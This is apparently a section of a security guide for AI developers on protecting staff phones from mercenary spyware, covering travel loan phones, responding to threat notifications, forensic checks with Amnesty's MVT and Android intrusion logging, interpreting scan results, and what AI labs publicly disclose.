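Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples, who has access to training secrets, is giving a talk at a five-day conference in Belgrade. The researcher counts as top tier for the trip because every other country's intelligence service can learn from the conference program where the researcher will be and when. The Serbian authorities are unlikely to make a visiting AI researcher a priority, since the known victims of spyware in Serbia are mostly local critics of the government.

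| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which phone to take | A loan iPhone in Lockdown Mode; the personal phone stays at home, switched off | The personal phone holds years of messages with colleagues |
| What to put on it | Maps, travel documents, a new Signal account and 12 contacts | Everything on the phone is something the researcher can afford to lose |
| Work chat and email | Neither; a colleague covers urgent questions for the week | Spyware could read both |
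| SIM card | The loan phone's US SIM card, roaming | A local card might bring the phone within a basic spyware license |
| Crossing the border | Phone off before landing, in both directions | Extraction tools get less from a phone that nobody has unlocked since it started |
| QR codes on research posters | Write down the title and find the paper later | Anybody can stick a new code over the real one |
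| Exchanging details with new contacts | Give out a work email address | The number goes back to the company after the trip |
| Dinner with collaborators | No discussion of unreleased work | Other people's phones are on the table |
| Return | Give the phone to the security team, which examines and erases it | The next borrower should get a clean phone |

The dinner is probably the hardest part. The researcher can control their own phone but not the eight others at the table, and people go to conferences to talk about their work. The researcher and their manager should agree before the trip which results are off limits, so the researcher doesn't have to decide during dinner.

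Suppose that on the researcher's way home, an officer at Belgrade airport takes the phone into another room for 40 minutes. The researcher gets it back, leaves it off and calls the security team from a colleague's phone. The team examines the phone, finds nothing and retires it anyway. The company loses the price of a phone, and at worst somebody has copied 12 names and a week of messages about lunch plans.

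## Responding to a threat notification

A remote spyware attack usually gives the phone's owner nothing to notice, so the first sign is often a threat notification, a warning from Apple, Google or WhatsApp that someone has targeted that user individually. The recipient should assume the attack was real, confirm that the notice is genuine, and get help before changing anything on the phone.

### What each company's notice means

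Apple calls its notices "high-confidence alerts" based only on its own investigations, which it says can never give absolute certainty. It doesn't reveal what led to a notice, because spyware operators could use that information to avoid detection. Access Now points out that recipients also don't learn whether the attack succeeded.

Some attacks succeed. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* says that researchers who examined recipients' phones after earlier rounds of notices confirmed "in many cases" that spyware had got in. Amnesty gives no percentage, and people who ask for an examination may not be typical, so this finding can't be used to estimate how likely a recipient's phone is to be infected. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that after a round of notices in October 2026, the threat researcher Costin Raiu had so far found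 no signs of compromise in the logs. Those attacks may have failed, or their traces may have disappeared.

SecurityWeek's *Apple Sends Fresh Wave of Spyware Notifications to French Users* reports that CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, takes a notification to mean that at least one device linked to the recipient's iCloud account was targeted. That device may not be the recipient's phone, so any iPad or Mac on the same account needs attention too.

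Access Now warns that notices often concern attempts from some months earlier. The infection may have ended by then, and the remaining evidence may be in the company's records rather than on the phone. If an attack in March leads to a notice in August, a company that keeps sign-in logs for only 90 days can't check whether an intruder used the employee's accounts in March, so keeping them for at least a year is safer.

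Apple used to send threat notifications by email and iMessage and display a banner on the recipient's account page. Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Apple also began showing them on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings, to make them harder to overlook. Apple still uses email and the account page, but no longer lists iMessage among its notification methods. The type of notice can vary with the phone's model and software, so someone with an older iPhone may get only the email.

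Google warns people about attacks on their accounts. SHARE CERT's *I may be targeted with spyware* notes that Google doesn't send notices about Android devices as Apple does about its own. Android users therefore get less warning of an attack on the phone itself. Google's *Government-backed attackers may be trying to steal your password* says the account warning means that government-backed attackers may have tried to get into the person's account or computer within about the last month. The attempt may have been only a phishing email.

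Google also does not give details of how it detected an attack or name the government it suspects. Google (2017) explained that, to protect its methods, it often delays warnings and sends them in batches. An account warning can still concern mercenary spyware. In December 2025, Google sent warnings to several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023.

WhatsApp can detect attacks that pass through its own service. In January 2025, it notified about 90 people, including journalists and activists, that spyware had targeted them, and it publicly named Paragon as the vendor. The attackers had sent PDFs that could infect a phone even if the user didn't open them. The notifications came fairly quickly, the month after WhatsApp disrupted the campaign, but recipients still needed to have their phones examined to find out whether the spyware had worked.

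| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the notice concerns | Devices on the person's Apple Account | The person's Google account or computer | The phone with the WhatsApp account |
| How it arrives | Lock Screen, Settings, email and account page | A warning in Gmail | A chat from WhatsApp Support |
| What it leaves out | The trigger, the attacker and whether the attack succeeded | The trigger, the exact time and the government involved | Whether the attack succeeded |
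| How to check it | Sign in at account.apple.com | Open Gmail directly, not through a link | Look for the blue checkmark and the system message that verifies the account |

People who have never received a notice may still have spyware on their phones. iVerify's *So You’ve Got an Apple Threat Notification, What Now?* argues that newer spyware is harder to detect, so fewer victims will get a warning. iVerify sells continuous monitoring and benefits from this view, but the Kaspersky case supports the point that spyware can go unnoticed for years.

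### How many notices go out

Apple has sent notices several times a year since 2021, to people in more than 150 countries, but does not say how many people received them. On August 13, 2026, it confirmed a round covering 110 countries, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026). The round in late October covered 99 countries, a figure Smalley took from a screenshot of a notice that Raiu had posted. A round in April 2024 covered 92, according to Amnesty. A country counts once whether Apple warned one person there or a thousand, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many people attackers are targeting.

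The August round was probably large. TechCrunch reported that Apple had sent an unusually large number of notices, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware*. The headline of Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) suggests a record number of recipients, but the researcher it quotes, John Scott-Railton, was describing the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the notices. Apple introduced the Lock Screen alert at about the same time, so more people may have posted simply because more of them saw the warning.

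France's CERT-FR knew of rounds of Apple threat notifications in March, April, June and September 2025, and later announced others on December 2, 2025, February 26, 2026 and August 13, 2026. That makes at least seven in under 18 months. When a new round is in the news, the security team should ask all staff to check their Apple account page, which takes a minute and may reveal a missed notice.

### How recipients react

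Many recipients look for help at the same time. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that Access Now and iVerify both received a surge of requests after the August round of notifications. Access Now has to check that a new applicant qualifies before it can start helping, so an employee who first looks for an expert on the day of the notice may lose several days.

Some recipients probably don't believe the notice. It arrives without evidence and concerns something they never noticed, which is also true of many scams. There are no public figures on how many people ignore these warnings. The Lock Screen alert should help people who overlook emails, but it may not persuade someone who thinks they are too unimportant for a government to spy on. Many engineers at an AI developer may think this. The security team can explain to them in advance who gets these notices and why.

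Repeat notices are also common enough to plan for. In October 2026, Ragıp Soylu, the Turkey bureau chief of Middle East Eye, posted that he had received his third notice of the year and called it a "badge of honour". The recipient should follow the whole procedure each time, even if earlier notices led to no harm, because the latest one could concern a new attack that worked. Google states that if its warning comes back after weeks or months, the company has detected new activity.

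Soylu and the Lebanese filmmaker Radwan Mortada both announced their notices publicly, though Scott-Railton believes that most recipients stay silent. He credits Apple's notices with bringing accountability, and takes the public posts as a sign that the more visible alerts are working. An employee of an AI developer has every right to post about a notice, but it is better to wait until an examiner has collected the evidence. The operator can learn from a post that the target knows about the attack, and strangers who see it may offer fake help.

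### Telling a real notice from a fake

Threat notifications are attractive to imitate because frightened recipients are easy to deceive. iVerify warns that impersonation is common in phishing, though it doesn't describe a particular campaign of fake notifications. In its notifications, Apple recommends steps such as turning on Lockdown Mode, but it never asks anyone to click a link, open a file, install an app or profile, or give a password or verification code by email or phone. MacRumors' *Apple Warns More Users About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2025) reports that the April 2025 notifications included a similar statement.

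The most reliable way to check an Apple threat notification is to type account.apple.com into the browser of another device and sign in. If the notification is genuine, a notice appears at the top of the page. Apple's emails come from threat-notifications@email.apple.com, but scammers can forge that address. Signing in may require a code that appears on the suspect phone. Reading a single code off its screen is an acceptable risk as long as the employee types the password on the other device.

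A fake WhatsApp or Signal warning might ask the recipient to scan a code to "secure" the account. Scanning it could link the attacker's device to the account and let the attacker read new messages. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns about phishing messages that disguise such requests. The attacker could also phone an employee and pretend to be from the company's security team, so staff should call the team back on a number they already have.

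If the account page shows no notice, the employee should still report the message, because the sender of a fake spyware warning may have deliberately chosen a researcher with access to training secrets.

### A timed response

The procedure below assumes that the notice is genuine and that the company has already hired a forensic examiner whom staff can call at any time.

| When | Employee | Security team |
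|---|---|---|
| First hour | Check the notice from another device; move the phone out of earshot; call the security team | End the phone's work sessions; call the examiner |
| First day | Let the examiner collect evidence; switch to a new phone in Lockdown Mode; change the main passwords; warn close contacts | Supply the new phone; search old sign-in logs; ask whether colleagues have had notices |
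| First week | Change the remaining passwords; store the old phone, switched off | Work out what the attacker could have learned; get legal advice; offer help to the family |

### The first hour

After checking the notice, the employee should stop using the phone for anything sensitive and leave it in a room where nobody is talking. They should contact the security team from another device, because a spyware operator with access to the phone could read their messages or listen to their calls.

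Airplane mode makes it harder for spyware to send anything out, but, as ANSSI's *Hygiène numérique des téléphones mobiles* (2025) notes, it doesn't stop the spyware from running. If the examiner answers within the hour, the employee should leave the phone alone and let the examiner decide. Otherwise, the employee can reasonably turn on airplane mode, check that Wi-Fi and Bluetooth are off too, and leave the phone plugged in.

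The security team can use the company's own systems to end every work session opened on the phone, without touching the phone or disturbing any evidence.

### The first day: update or preserve the evidence?

Official advice on how to respond to a notification conflicts. Access Now's page for recipients recommends updating the phone, turning on Lockdown Mode and making a backup, in that order. The update closes known flaws. The first two steps also restart the phone, which may remove spyware that can't survive a restart.

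CERT-FR's *Téléphones mobiles* (2025) strongly advises recipients not to handle the phone at all and to contact the agency. iVerify also advises getting expert help before a restart or an update, either of which may destroy evidence along with the spyware. It adds that some tools for copying a phone's full file system may not work on the latest software, so an update can limit the examination even if the traces survive.

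A phone that stays on gradually overwrites its own records, and Access Now says this happens every minute. An employee who leaves the phone on but untouched for a week while looking for an expert could therefore lose some of the evidence they were trying to keep.

The evidence is worth some trouble for an AI developer. It may reveal when the attack happened, which determines how many months of messages and meetings the company has to treat as exposed. It may also help Apple or Google find the flaw and protect other staff. A sensible default is to wait up to a day for an examiner, then proceed as follows:

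1. If no examiner has collected the evidence by then, back up the phone to a computer that has no access to work systems.
2. If a replacement phone is available, switch the old phone off and keep it.
3. If there is no replacement, restart the old phone, install the latest software and turn on Lockdown Mode or Android's Advanced Protection.

Anyone who is in physical danger, or who can't avoid using the phone for sensitive conversations, should go straight to the third step without waiting. For most employees of an AI developer, though, the conflict is largely resolved once the company gives them another phone, because they can leave the old one as it is for the examiner and stop using a phone that may be infected.

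### Replace the phone or reset it?

Citizen Lab's *Steps to Be Safer After a Possible Targeting*, written for people with an official notice about their WhatsApp account, recommends replacing the phone. A factory reset is cheaper and would remove most known spyware, but Citizen Lab didn't know for every model whether the spyware in question could survive one, and warned that a reset would probably destroy the evidence. In separate advice about Pegasus, Citizen Lab says it believes an infection can survive a reset on some Android phones, but doesn't know the full range of models affected.

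Access Now also advises against erasing the phone, partly because that won't necessarily prevent a new infection. A replacement phone could also be infected if the operator still has a working exploit, so it needs the latest software and a hardened mode before the employee signs in to anything. The other Apple devices on the account should also go into Lockdown Mode once the examiner has finished with them.

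Employers that can afford it should replace the phone by default. An employee who has to keep the old phone should reset it only after someone has collected the evidence, and even then shouldn't use it for work again.

It is safest to set up the new phone from scratch and install only the apps the employee needs. They can keep their number if changing it would be a nuisance. Citizen Lab points out that the attacker probably knows the current number but may also learn the new one.

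### Passwords and people

After a possible infection, the employee has to change their passwords, but not on the old phone, where spyware could read the new ones as they type. Citizen Lab advises getting the replacement phone first, then changing the passwords. A clean computer works just as well and lets the employee start on the first day.

The first accounts to secure are the main email account and the Apple or Google account, because an attacker who controls those can reset the passwords to many others. Most large services list signed-in devices and let the owner remove one remotely. This is better than logging out on the suspect phone, which would disturb the evidence. If the employee used an authenticator app on that phone, they should set it up again with every account, in case the spyware copied its secrets.

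The employee should then use a clean device to warn the people whose conversations were on the phone. Mortada told Smalley that he worried about his sources' safety as well as his own. For a researcher, the equivalents of sources are close collaborators, a manager and anyone in a private group chat about unreleased work. The employee should also tell their partner, because CERT-FR lists relatives of people in prominent or sensitive positions as possible spyware targets. The warning can be short, but it should say that somebody may have read their messages, that they shouldn't trust anything unusual from the old account, and that they should check for threat notifications of their own.

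### The first week

Even if the examiner finds nothing, the phone may have been infected. Access Now explains that good investigators rarely guarantee that somebody is safe, because spyware hides its traces. The company should base its response on what the phone could have exposed, without waiting for proof of infection.

The security team should list the accounts, chats and documents that were on the phone, along with any important meetings the owner carried it into. If the owner discussed a plan to restrict access to a new model's weights, for example, the company might change the plan. The team should also compare notifications across the company. A single notification may relate to an employee's family or politics, but notifications to three people who work on the same model suggest that somebody is targeting the model.

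Access Now recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting an attack to the authorities, because reporting isn't safe for everyone. An employee with relatives abroad may not want any government to have a record of the case, and the attacker could be an agency of the employee's own country. Citizen Lab says that people targeted with advanced spyware may also face threats to their physical safety. The company should ask the employee directly about such threats and offer help at home if they want it.

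### What changes for an employee

Apple notifies the person and not the employer, so a company will find out about a notice on a researcher's personal iPhone only if the researcher reports it. According to Google's *Government-backed attack alerts*, an employer's administrator receives an alert when Google detects a suspected attack on a staff member's work account, though it may be a false alarm. A security team can therefore receive regular alerts about work email without learning of attacks on the same people's personal phones.

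Attackers do target company executives' personal phones. Over about three years, ANSSI dealt with multiple phone compromises among senior government figures and executive committee members in strategic industries, according to CERT-FR's report. Most of these attacks targeted the victim's personal phone.

Employees also have fewer sources of help than the usual victims. Apple refers recipients to Access Now's helpline, which serves only civil society, such as journalists and human rights defenders. Amnesty and Citizen Lab have similar limits, and Citizen Lab doesn't keep a list of experts for people outside civil society. It counts academics as civil society, so a researcher who also has a university post could ask it for help. Staff in France can call CERT-FR, which uses a banner on its page for *Mobile phones* (2025) to ask people notified on August 13, 2026 to get in touch as soon as possible.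 Everyone else will probably need a private firm, such as iVerify, which works with businesses. The company should agree on terms with a firm before it needs one.

None of this helps if the employee keeps quiet. They may have broken a rule by keeping work chats on the phone, or may fear that their manager will see them as a security risk. The examination is another deterrent, because it could expose private messages and photos. Access Now holds that investigators should see as little of this material as possible. An employer can address these worries with written promises:

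- Nobody faces discipline for reporting a notice, or for any work data that the examiner finds on the phone.
- The company supplies a replacement phone the same day and pays for the examination.
- An outside firm examines the phone. It tells the company whether it found spyware and which work data was at risk, but doesn't pass on personal content.
- Only a few named people learn who received the notice, and the employee's manager isn't one of them unless the employee agrees.
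- Any limit on access to sensitive systems ends once the employee has a clean phone and new credentials, and has no effect on pay or promotion.

The company shouldn't promise the employee complete secrecy. If the attacker took personal data the company is responsible for, the law may require it to tell others. In the EU, for example, it generally has 72 hours after learning of such a breach to notify the regulator. The company also can't promise to leave the employee's work sessions open while it investigates. Staff will accept these limits more easily if they hear about them before a notice arrives.

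Relatives and former employees should be able to call the same phone number. The Trenchant developer, for example, had already left the company when he received his threat notification.

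## Examining a phone for spyware

An examiner who receives a phone after a threat notification rarely finds the spyware itself. Apple and Google stop outsiders from reading most of the operating system's storage, and a restart may already have removed the spyware. Examiners therefore search the phone's records for indicators of compromise, such as process names or web addresses that researchers have linked to known spyware. A match is often good evidence of an attack, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the phone is clean.

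The best-known free tool for finding traces of spyware on a phone is Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT). According to its *Introduction*, MVT is for technologists and investigators, not for people who want to check their own phones. A security team should still understand how MVT works, because the team has to decide what to do with the result.

### What an iPhone can provide

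A backup to a computer is the richest evidence an iPhone owner can easily produce. It contains only part of the phone's storage, but includes messages, details of their attachments, app permissions and a history of how much data each process has used. If the owner encrypts the backup, it also includes call history and Safari browsing history.

The data-use history is valuable because spyware has to send out what it steals. According to MVT's list of records, processes without a valid bundle ID, the identifier that an ordinary app carries, may need particular attention. One of the databases covers only mobile data, so spyware that waits for Wi-Fi before sending anything may barely show up there.

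The owner can also create a diagnostic archive, called a sysdiagnose, by briefly pressing both volume buttons and the side button together. It contains technical logs, including crash logs and a file called shutdown.log. When an iPhone shuts down, it signals every running process to close, and shutdown.log lists any that don't close in time, along with their location in the phone's storage. This log has revealed spyware that was slow to close. The phone adds an entry only when it shuts down, so restarting it every night can create evidence, although it can also destroy evidence.

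Crash logs are often inconclusive, as in the NICKNAME dispute. A full copy of the phone's file system would settle more questions, if the examiner can get one.

### Why Android has usually offered less

Android keeps many of its logs in fixed-size storage areas and overwrites the oldest entries as new ones arrive. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) explains that the most detailed system log fills up quickly and that the phone keeps only a limited number of crash records. People often ask for help months or years after a suspected attack, by which time these logs are long gone.

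Android backups contain little of use to an examiner. Android bug reports, the diagnostic files that engineers use to trace faults, also vary between manufacturers and Android versions, according to MVT's *Methodology for Android forensic*. A clean result from an Android phone has therefore usually been weaker evidence that the phone is free of spyware than a clean result from an iPhone.

### Intrusion logging

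Google introduced intrusion logging in May 2026 to fill this gap. It is an optional part of Advanced Protection and records when apps start, when they are installed or removed, which web addresses each app looks up and when the phone is unlocked. At launch it worked only on Pixel phones. It doesn't record anything that happened before the owner turned it on, so staff with compatible phones should turn it on now.

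The phone encrypts the logs and uploads them to the owner's Google account, by default once a day. Google can't read them, because the owner's account password and screen lock protect the keys. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* says that the company stores them for 12 months and that nobody can delete them sooner, even by closing the account. An intruder who takes over the phone therefore can't erase logs already uploaded, though spyware with full control might be able to interfere with new ones.

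The same rule creates a risk for the owner. The logs include websites visited in Chrome's Incognito mode, though not the specific pages. Someone who can force the owner to unlock the phone, such as a border officer, might be able to download up to a year of this history. A loan phone with its own Google account avoids most of this risk.

In *Android Intrusion Logs*, Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot tested the feature for iVerify on a Pixel 10 Pro. The logs they collected contained between about 93,000 and nearly 600,000 events, and the largest covered more than three weeks. In one three-minute test, an investigator connected to the phone and removed an app, and the log preserved all 19 commands. The log also recorded a digital fingerprint of each program that ran, which lets an examiner recognize a malicious program even if it has a harmless-looking name.

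The test also found gaps in the log. If an app looks up web addresses through its own encrypted service, as Chrome can, the log misses those lookups. Google suggests turning off Secure DNS in Chrome and turning on Private DNS in Android's settings, which keeps the lookups encrypted but lets the phone record them. The log also didn't show which Wi-Fi networks the phone had joined, although Google lists Wi-Fi connections among the recorded events. The last 12 to 24 hours may be missing too, so an examiner who collects the log on the day of an attack should collect it again a day or two later.

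### Running MVT on an iPhone backup

An examiner normally does this work on a computer with no access to the company's systems. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. **Make the backup.** Connect the iPhone to a Mac, select it in Finder, check "Encrypt local backup", choose a password and start the backup. MVT's *Backup with iTunes app* gives the equivalent steps for Windows and says it may take up to 30 minutes. The phone should stay unlocked throughout.
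2. **Decrypt a copy.** The command `mvt-ios decrypt-backup` asks for the password and writes a readable version to a new folder. The encrypted original stays as it was.
3. **Get the latest indicators.** The command `mvt-ios download-iocs` downloads public lists from Amnesty and other researchers.
4. **Extract and compare.** The command `mvt-ios check-backup` sorts the phone's records into separate files for messages, browsing history, data use and so on. It then compares them with the indicators and saves any matches in files whose names end in "_detected".
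5. **Read the timeline.** MVT also combines the records into one file, `timeline.csv`, in order of time.

The examiner should turn off MVT's network access before the fourth step. Otherwise, as MVT's *Indicators of Compromise (IOCs)* explains, the software contacts any shortened links it recognizes to find out where they lead. That request could reveal to a spyware operator that somebody is examining the phone.

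MVT looks for single values, such as a domain name, email address or file name. It can't search for a combination of events, so a person has to find those in the timeline. For example, an attachment might arrive at 2:14 a.m., its folder might be empty 20 seconds later, and a process nobody recognizes might use 3 megabytes of mobile data at 2:16. None of these entries would match a list of indicators, but together they would justify a much closer look. Kaspersky's researchers used MVT's timeline in this way to reconstruct Operation Triangulation, according to the company's report quoted by Schneier.

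For an Android phone, a separate program called AndroidQF collects the data and MVT analyzes it. AndroidQF can also collect the intrusion logs. When Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot tested MVT's support for these logs, a bug gave every security event the same label. An examiner should therefore check that the software is up to date or read the original logs.

### What a match means

The meaning of a match depends on where MVT finds it. A known spyware address in a text message shows that somebody sent the link, which the owner may never have opened. The same address in the browsing history suggests that the phone loaded the page, but the exploit may still have failed. The name of a known spyware process in the data-use history is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the spyware ran.

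Matches can also have innocent causes. An employee who reads about spyware for work may have received a list of malicious addresses from a colleague, and MVT would flag those messages. An examiner should therefore look at the surrounding events and, for a serious finding, ask a second group to check the data independently. Access Now says investigators may seek such a check to confirm their results.

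According to MVT's documentation, public indicators alone can't establish that a phone is clean, because they can miss recent traces. A reliable examination also requires private indicators, which research groups withhold, partly because spyware vendors read the public lists too. An AI developer's security team could learn to run MVT in a day, but it wouldn't have those private indicators. Its own check is useful as a quick first look but can't replace an outside specialist after a threat notification.

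### How infections get missed

New spyware has no published indicators. *UltraMob* (2026), a report by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, describes previously unknown spyware for iPhones and Android phones. The report came out on November 30, 2026, but some of the web addresses behind the spyware had been in use since November 2025. An examiner who checked an infected phone against public lists would have found no match until somebody published indicators.

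UltraMob would also have passed MVT's check for iPhone apps from outside the App Store. It posed as a support app and was on the App Store for six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026).

Vendors of better-established spyware try to keep examiners from detecting it. Access Now says the leading vendors test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. iVerify's *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update* reports that Predator monitored shutdown.log, a log examiners use, presumably to avoid leaving a trace there.

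iOS 26, which Apple released in September 2025, erased some of this evidence. Each restart replaced the contents of shutdown.log instead of adding to them, so anyone who updated and then restarted lost the older entries. Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2 (Frielingsdorf 2026, *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log*, iVerify). It isn't clear whether the original change was deliberate.

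The loss mainly affects investigations of old attacks. Frielingsdorf explains that versions of Pegasus and Predator from before 2023 left these traces, and that detecting newer versions depends on other evidence. Delaying updates to protect the log would therefore be a mistake. A person who wants to keep old evidence can save a diagnostic archive and an encrypted backup, then update the same day.

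Saved data becomes more useful as researchers publish new indicators. MVT can check records it extracted earlier against a new list. An examiner who kept an employee's records from October 2026 could check them for UltraMob in December, even if the phone no longer existed.

### What commercial scanners have found

A scanner app on an iPhone runs in a sandbox like any other app, so it can't inspect the parts of the system where advanced spyware runs. iVerify partly gets around this by asking the owner to generate a diagnostic file and send it to the company. *Detecting Pegasus Infections* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the service compares the file with known spyware and also uses general rules and machine learning to look for unusual activity. This gives it some chance of detecting undocumented spyware. When the service launched, a $1 app allowed one check a month, while paying customers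 got regular checks.

iVerify has published several infection rates, which are the best public figures on how often such scans find anything.

| Published | Scans | Detections | Rate per 1,000 scans, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2,500 | 7, all Pegasus | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 18,000 more | 11 more, all Pegasus | About 1.5 for both rounds together |
| November 2026, consumers | Hundreds of thousands | Not given | 1.07 |
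| November 2026, companies | Not given | Not given | 0.7 |

The early figures are not fully consistent. Seven detections in 2,500 scans is 2.8 per 1,000, and 18 in about 20,500 is 0.9, not 1.5. Frielingsdorf (2025), in *How Democratizing Threat Hunting is Changing Mobile Security*, attributes the 11 new detections to December alone, so iVerify may have left out scans from later months. The same article says the company counted only infections it could prove, but Frielingsdorf (2024), in *iVerify Mobile Threat Investigation Uncovers New Pegasus Samples*, called one of the first seven a "potential" infection.

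The bigger problem is that people chose to be scanned, so they were not a random sample. Frielingsdorf acknowledged that the first group included many journalists, officials and executives, as well as people who already suspected an infection. The rate fell once press coverage brought in a wider group, as expected if the first sample overstated the risk. But even the wider group consisted of people worried enough to install a security app, so none of these rates can be applied to phone users in general.

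The early rates also don't show how many phones were infected at the time of the scan, since all of the first seven cases dated from 2021 to 2023. But the scans did find attacks that other warnings had missed. In about half the cases, Apple had not sent the target a threat notification.

The 2026 figures also include criminal attacks. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that about 75% of detections involved criminals using the Coruna or DarkSword exploit kits, and the other 25% were mercenary spyware. If that split holds for both consumer and company scans, iVerify found mercenary spyware in roughly 0.27 per 1,000 consumer scans and 0.18 per 1,000 company scans. A company may scan the same phone many times a year, so these rates are not the share of phones infected.

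All of these figures come from a firm that sells scans. They include only the infections it found, not how many it missed, which is what an employee with a clean result most needs to know.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a scan depends on how likely an infection was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan finds 60% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of clean phones. Nobody knows the true rates for any of these tools.

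If 100 of 10,000 phones are infected, or 1%, the test finds 60 of them and misses 40. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean phones and passes the other 9,801. A phone that passes has a 40 in 9,841 chance of being infected, or about 0.4%. A flagged phone has a 60 in 159 chance, or about 38%, so most flagged phones are clean.

A phone whose owner has received a threat notification is more likely to be infected before it is tested. If that chance is 50%, 5,000 of the same 10,000 phones would be infected. The test would miss 2,000 of these and pass 4,950 clean phones, so a phone that passes would still have about a 29% chance of being infected (2,000 in 6,950).

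If *p* is the chance of infection before the test, the chance after a clean result is 0.4*p* / (0.4*p* + 0.99(1 − *p*)).

| Chance before the test | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 38% |
| 50% | 29% | 98% |

The test may do much worse against new spyware. If it found only 20% of infections, a clean result after a notification would lower the chance that the phone is infected from 50% to about 45%. Repeating the scan wouldn't help much, because it would probably miss the same spyware again. Examining a different kind of evidence, or checking the same data later against new indicators, is more likely to change the result.

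A clean scan is therefore no reason to keep using the phone after a threat notification. If a routine scan is positive, a specialist should examine the phone promptly, but the company shouldn't tell the employee that their phone is infected until the specialist confirms it.

### Who sees the private data

The most useful evidence from an iPhone is also the most private. SocialTIC's *How to obtain and document informed consent during a forensic investigation?*, a guide for groups that examine activists' phones, describes what each source of evidence usually contains. The table adds intrusion logs, which the guide doesn't cover.

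| Source | Private content |
|---|---|
| iPhone backup | Photos, contacts, calendar, notes and messages |
| iPhone diagnostic archive | Usually little, but some logs may contain usernames or email addresses |
| Android bug report | Installed apps and previous Wi-Fi networks |
| AndroidQF collection | Installed apps and file names; text messages if the owner agrees |
| Intrusion logs | Websites visited and apps used |

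An encrypted iPhone backup also holds the owner's saved passwords. If somebody stole a decrypted copy from an examiner's computer, the theft could do nearly as much damage as the spyware. The backup includes messages from friends and relatives who never agreed to an examination.

The examiner can reduce this risk by starting with the diagnostic archive and asking for a backup only if the archive isn't enough. If a backup is needed, the employee can watch the examiner decrypt it, extract the relevant records and delete the decrypted copy. The employee can then keep the encrypted original on a drive at home, so that it is available for a later check but the company has no copy.

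MVT's license prohibits using it on the phone of anyone who hasn't consented, but employees may feel unable to refuse an examination that their employer is paying for. A written agreement between the employee, the employer and an outside examiner helps if it answers the questions in SocialTIC's guide, such as what the examiner will collect, who will see it, how long they will keep it and what risks the examination carries. The examiner should give the full report to the employee, and give the employer only the limited findings and the probable date of the attack. An employee who refuses shouldn't face discipline, but the company can reasonably cut off that phone's access to work accounts.

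Some commercial tools suit this arrangement. iVerify's *Threat Hunter IR* advertises a product that collects diagnostic data without device management, so an employer can have a personal phone examined without taking control of it. But Access Now warns that a company with access to a phone's data gets a detailed picture of the owner's life. A firm that holds such data on every researcher at an AI developer is also an attractive target, so the contract should require it to delete the data after a fixed period.

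### When routine scans are worth the cost

iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole told Smalley that an average Fortune 500 company has about 65 infections a year. These companies employ roughly 60,000 people on average, so the same rate would mean about one infection a year at an AI developer with 1,000 employees. If a quarter of infections are mercenary spyware, that is one case every four years. The true figure could be well above this for a company whose staff are unusually attractive targets.

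False alarms would be much more common under the illustrative 1% rate. Scanning all 1,000 employees every month would produce about 120 a year, each of which might worry an employee and take up a specialist's time. Scanning only the 50 people in the top tier every three months would produce about two a year.

Quarterly scans are worth the cost for the top tier, as is an extra scan after a high-risk trip. They may find an infection that triggered no threat notification, and they preserve logs that the phone would otherwise overwrite. People in the middle tier could have one scan a year and another whenever something worries them. Android users in both tiers should turn on intrusion logging. Employees have to do this themselves on each phone, since Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot found no way for an employer to manage it.

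The case for scanning everybody else is weaker, even though many of the infected employees in iVerify's data were ordinary staff rather than executives. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) describes growing evidence that attacks have become less selective. But most of the infections iVerify found came from the Coruna and DarkSword kits, and the known versions of both fail on up-to-date iPhones. For staff in the bottom tier, checking that the phone has the latest software costs less than a scan and prevents these infections instead of finding them afterward.

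## What AI developers are known to do about staff phones

Little is public about what AI developers do about their staff's personal phones. Reporters have described closed offices, intelligence veterans on staff and training against foreign spies at the largest developers. None of these companies is known to have published a rule on how staff must protect their own phones or what work they may keep on them.

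### Rules on personal phones

Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. We can't infer a phone policy from this general statement, because a company could do all of this and either let staff read internal chat on a five-year-old phone or ban work on personal phones altogether.

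Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, made before its shares began trading in November 2026, is no more specific about phones. According to Constantin, Anthropic warns in it that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff once they are hired. Spyware is one way to collect material for such pressure. But companies include these warnings so that investors can't later complain that a risk was hidden, and they don't commit the company to any particular defense.

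OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have not publicized a rule about staff phones either. Recent reporting barely covers xAI and the Chinese developers, so outsiders know even less about their rules. Any of these companies may have an unpublished rule, or one on a web page that few people read. Someone considering a job at an AI developer can check its trust center, the part of its website that describes its security to customers, and ask for the policy on personal phones before accepting.

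### Offices and security hires

Constantin's article summarizes a *Financial Times* report of November 24, 2026, which cites a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff.

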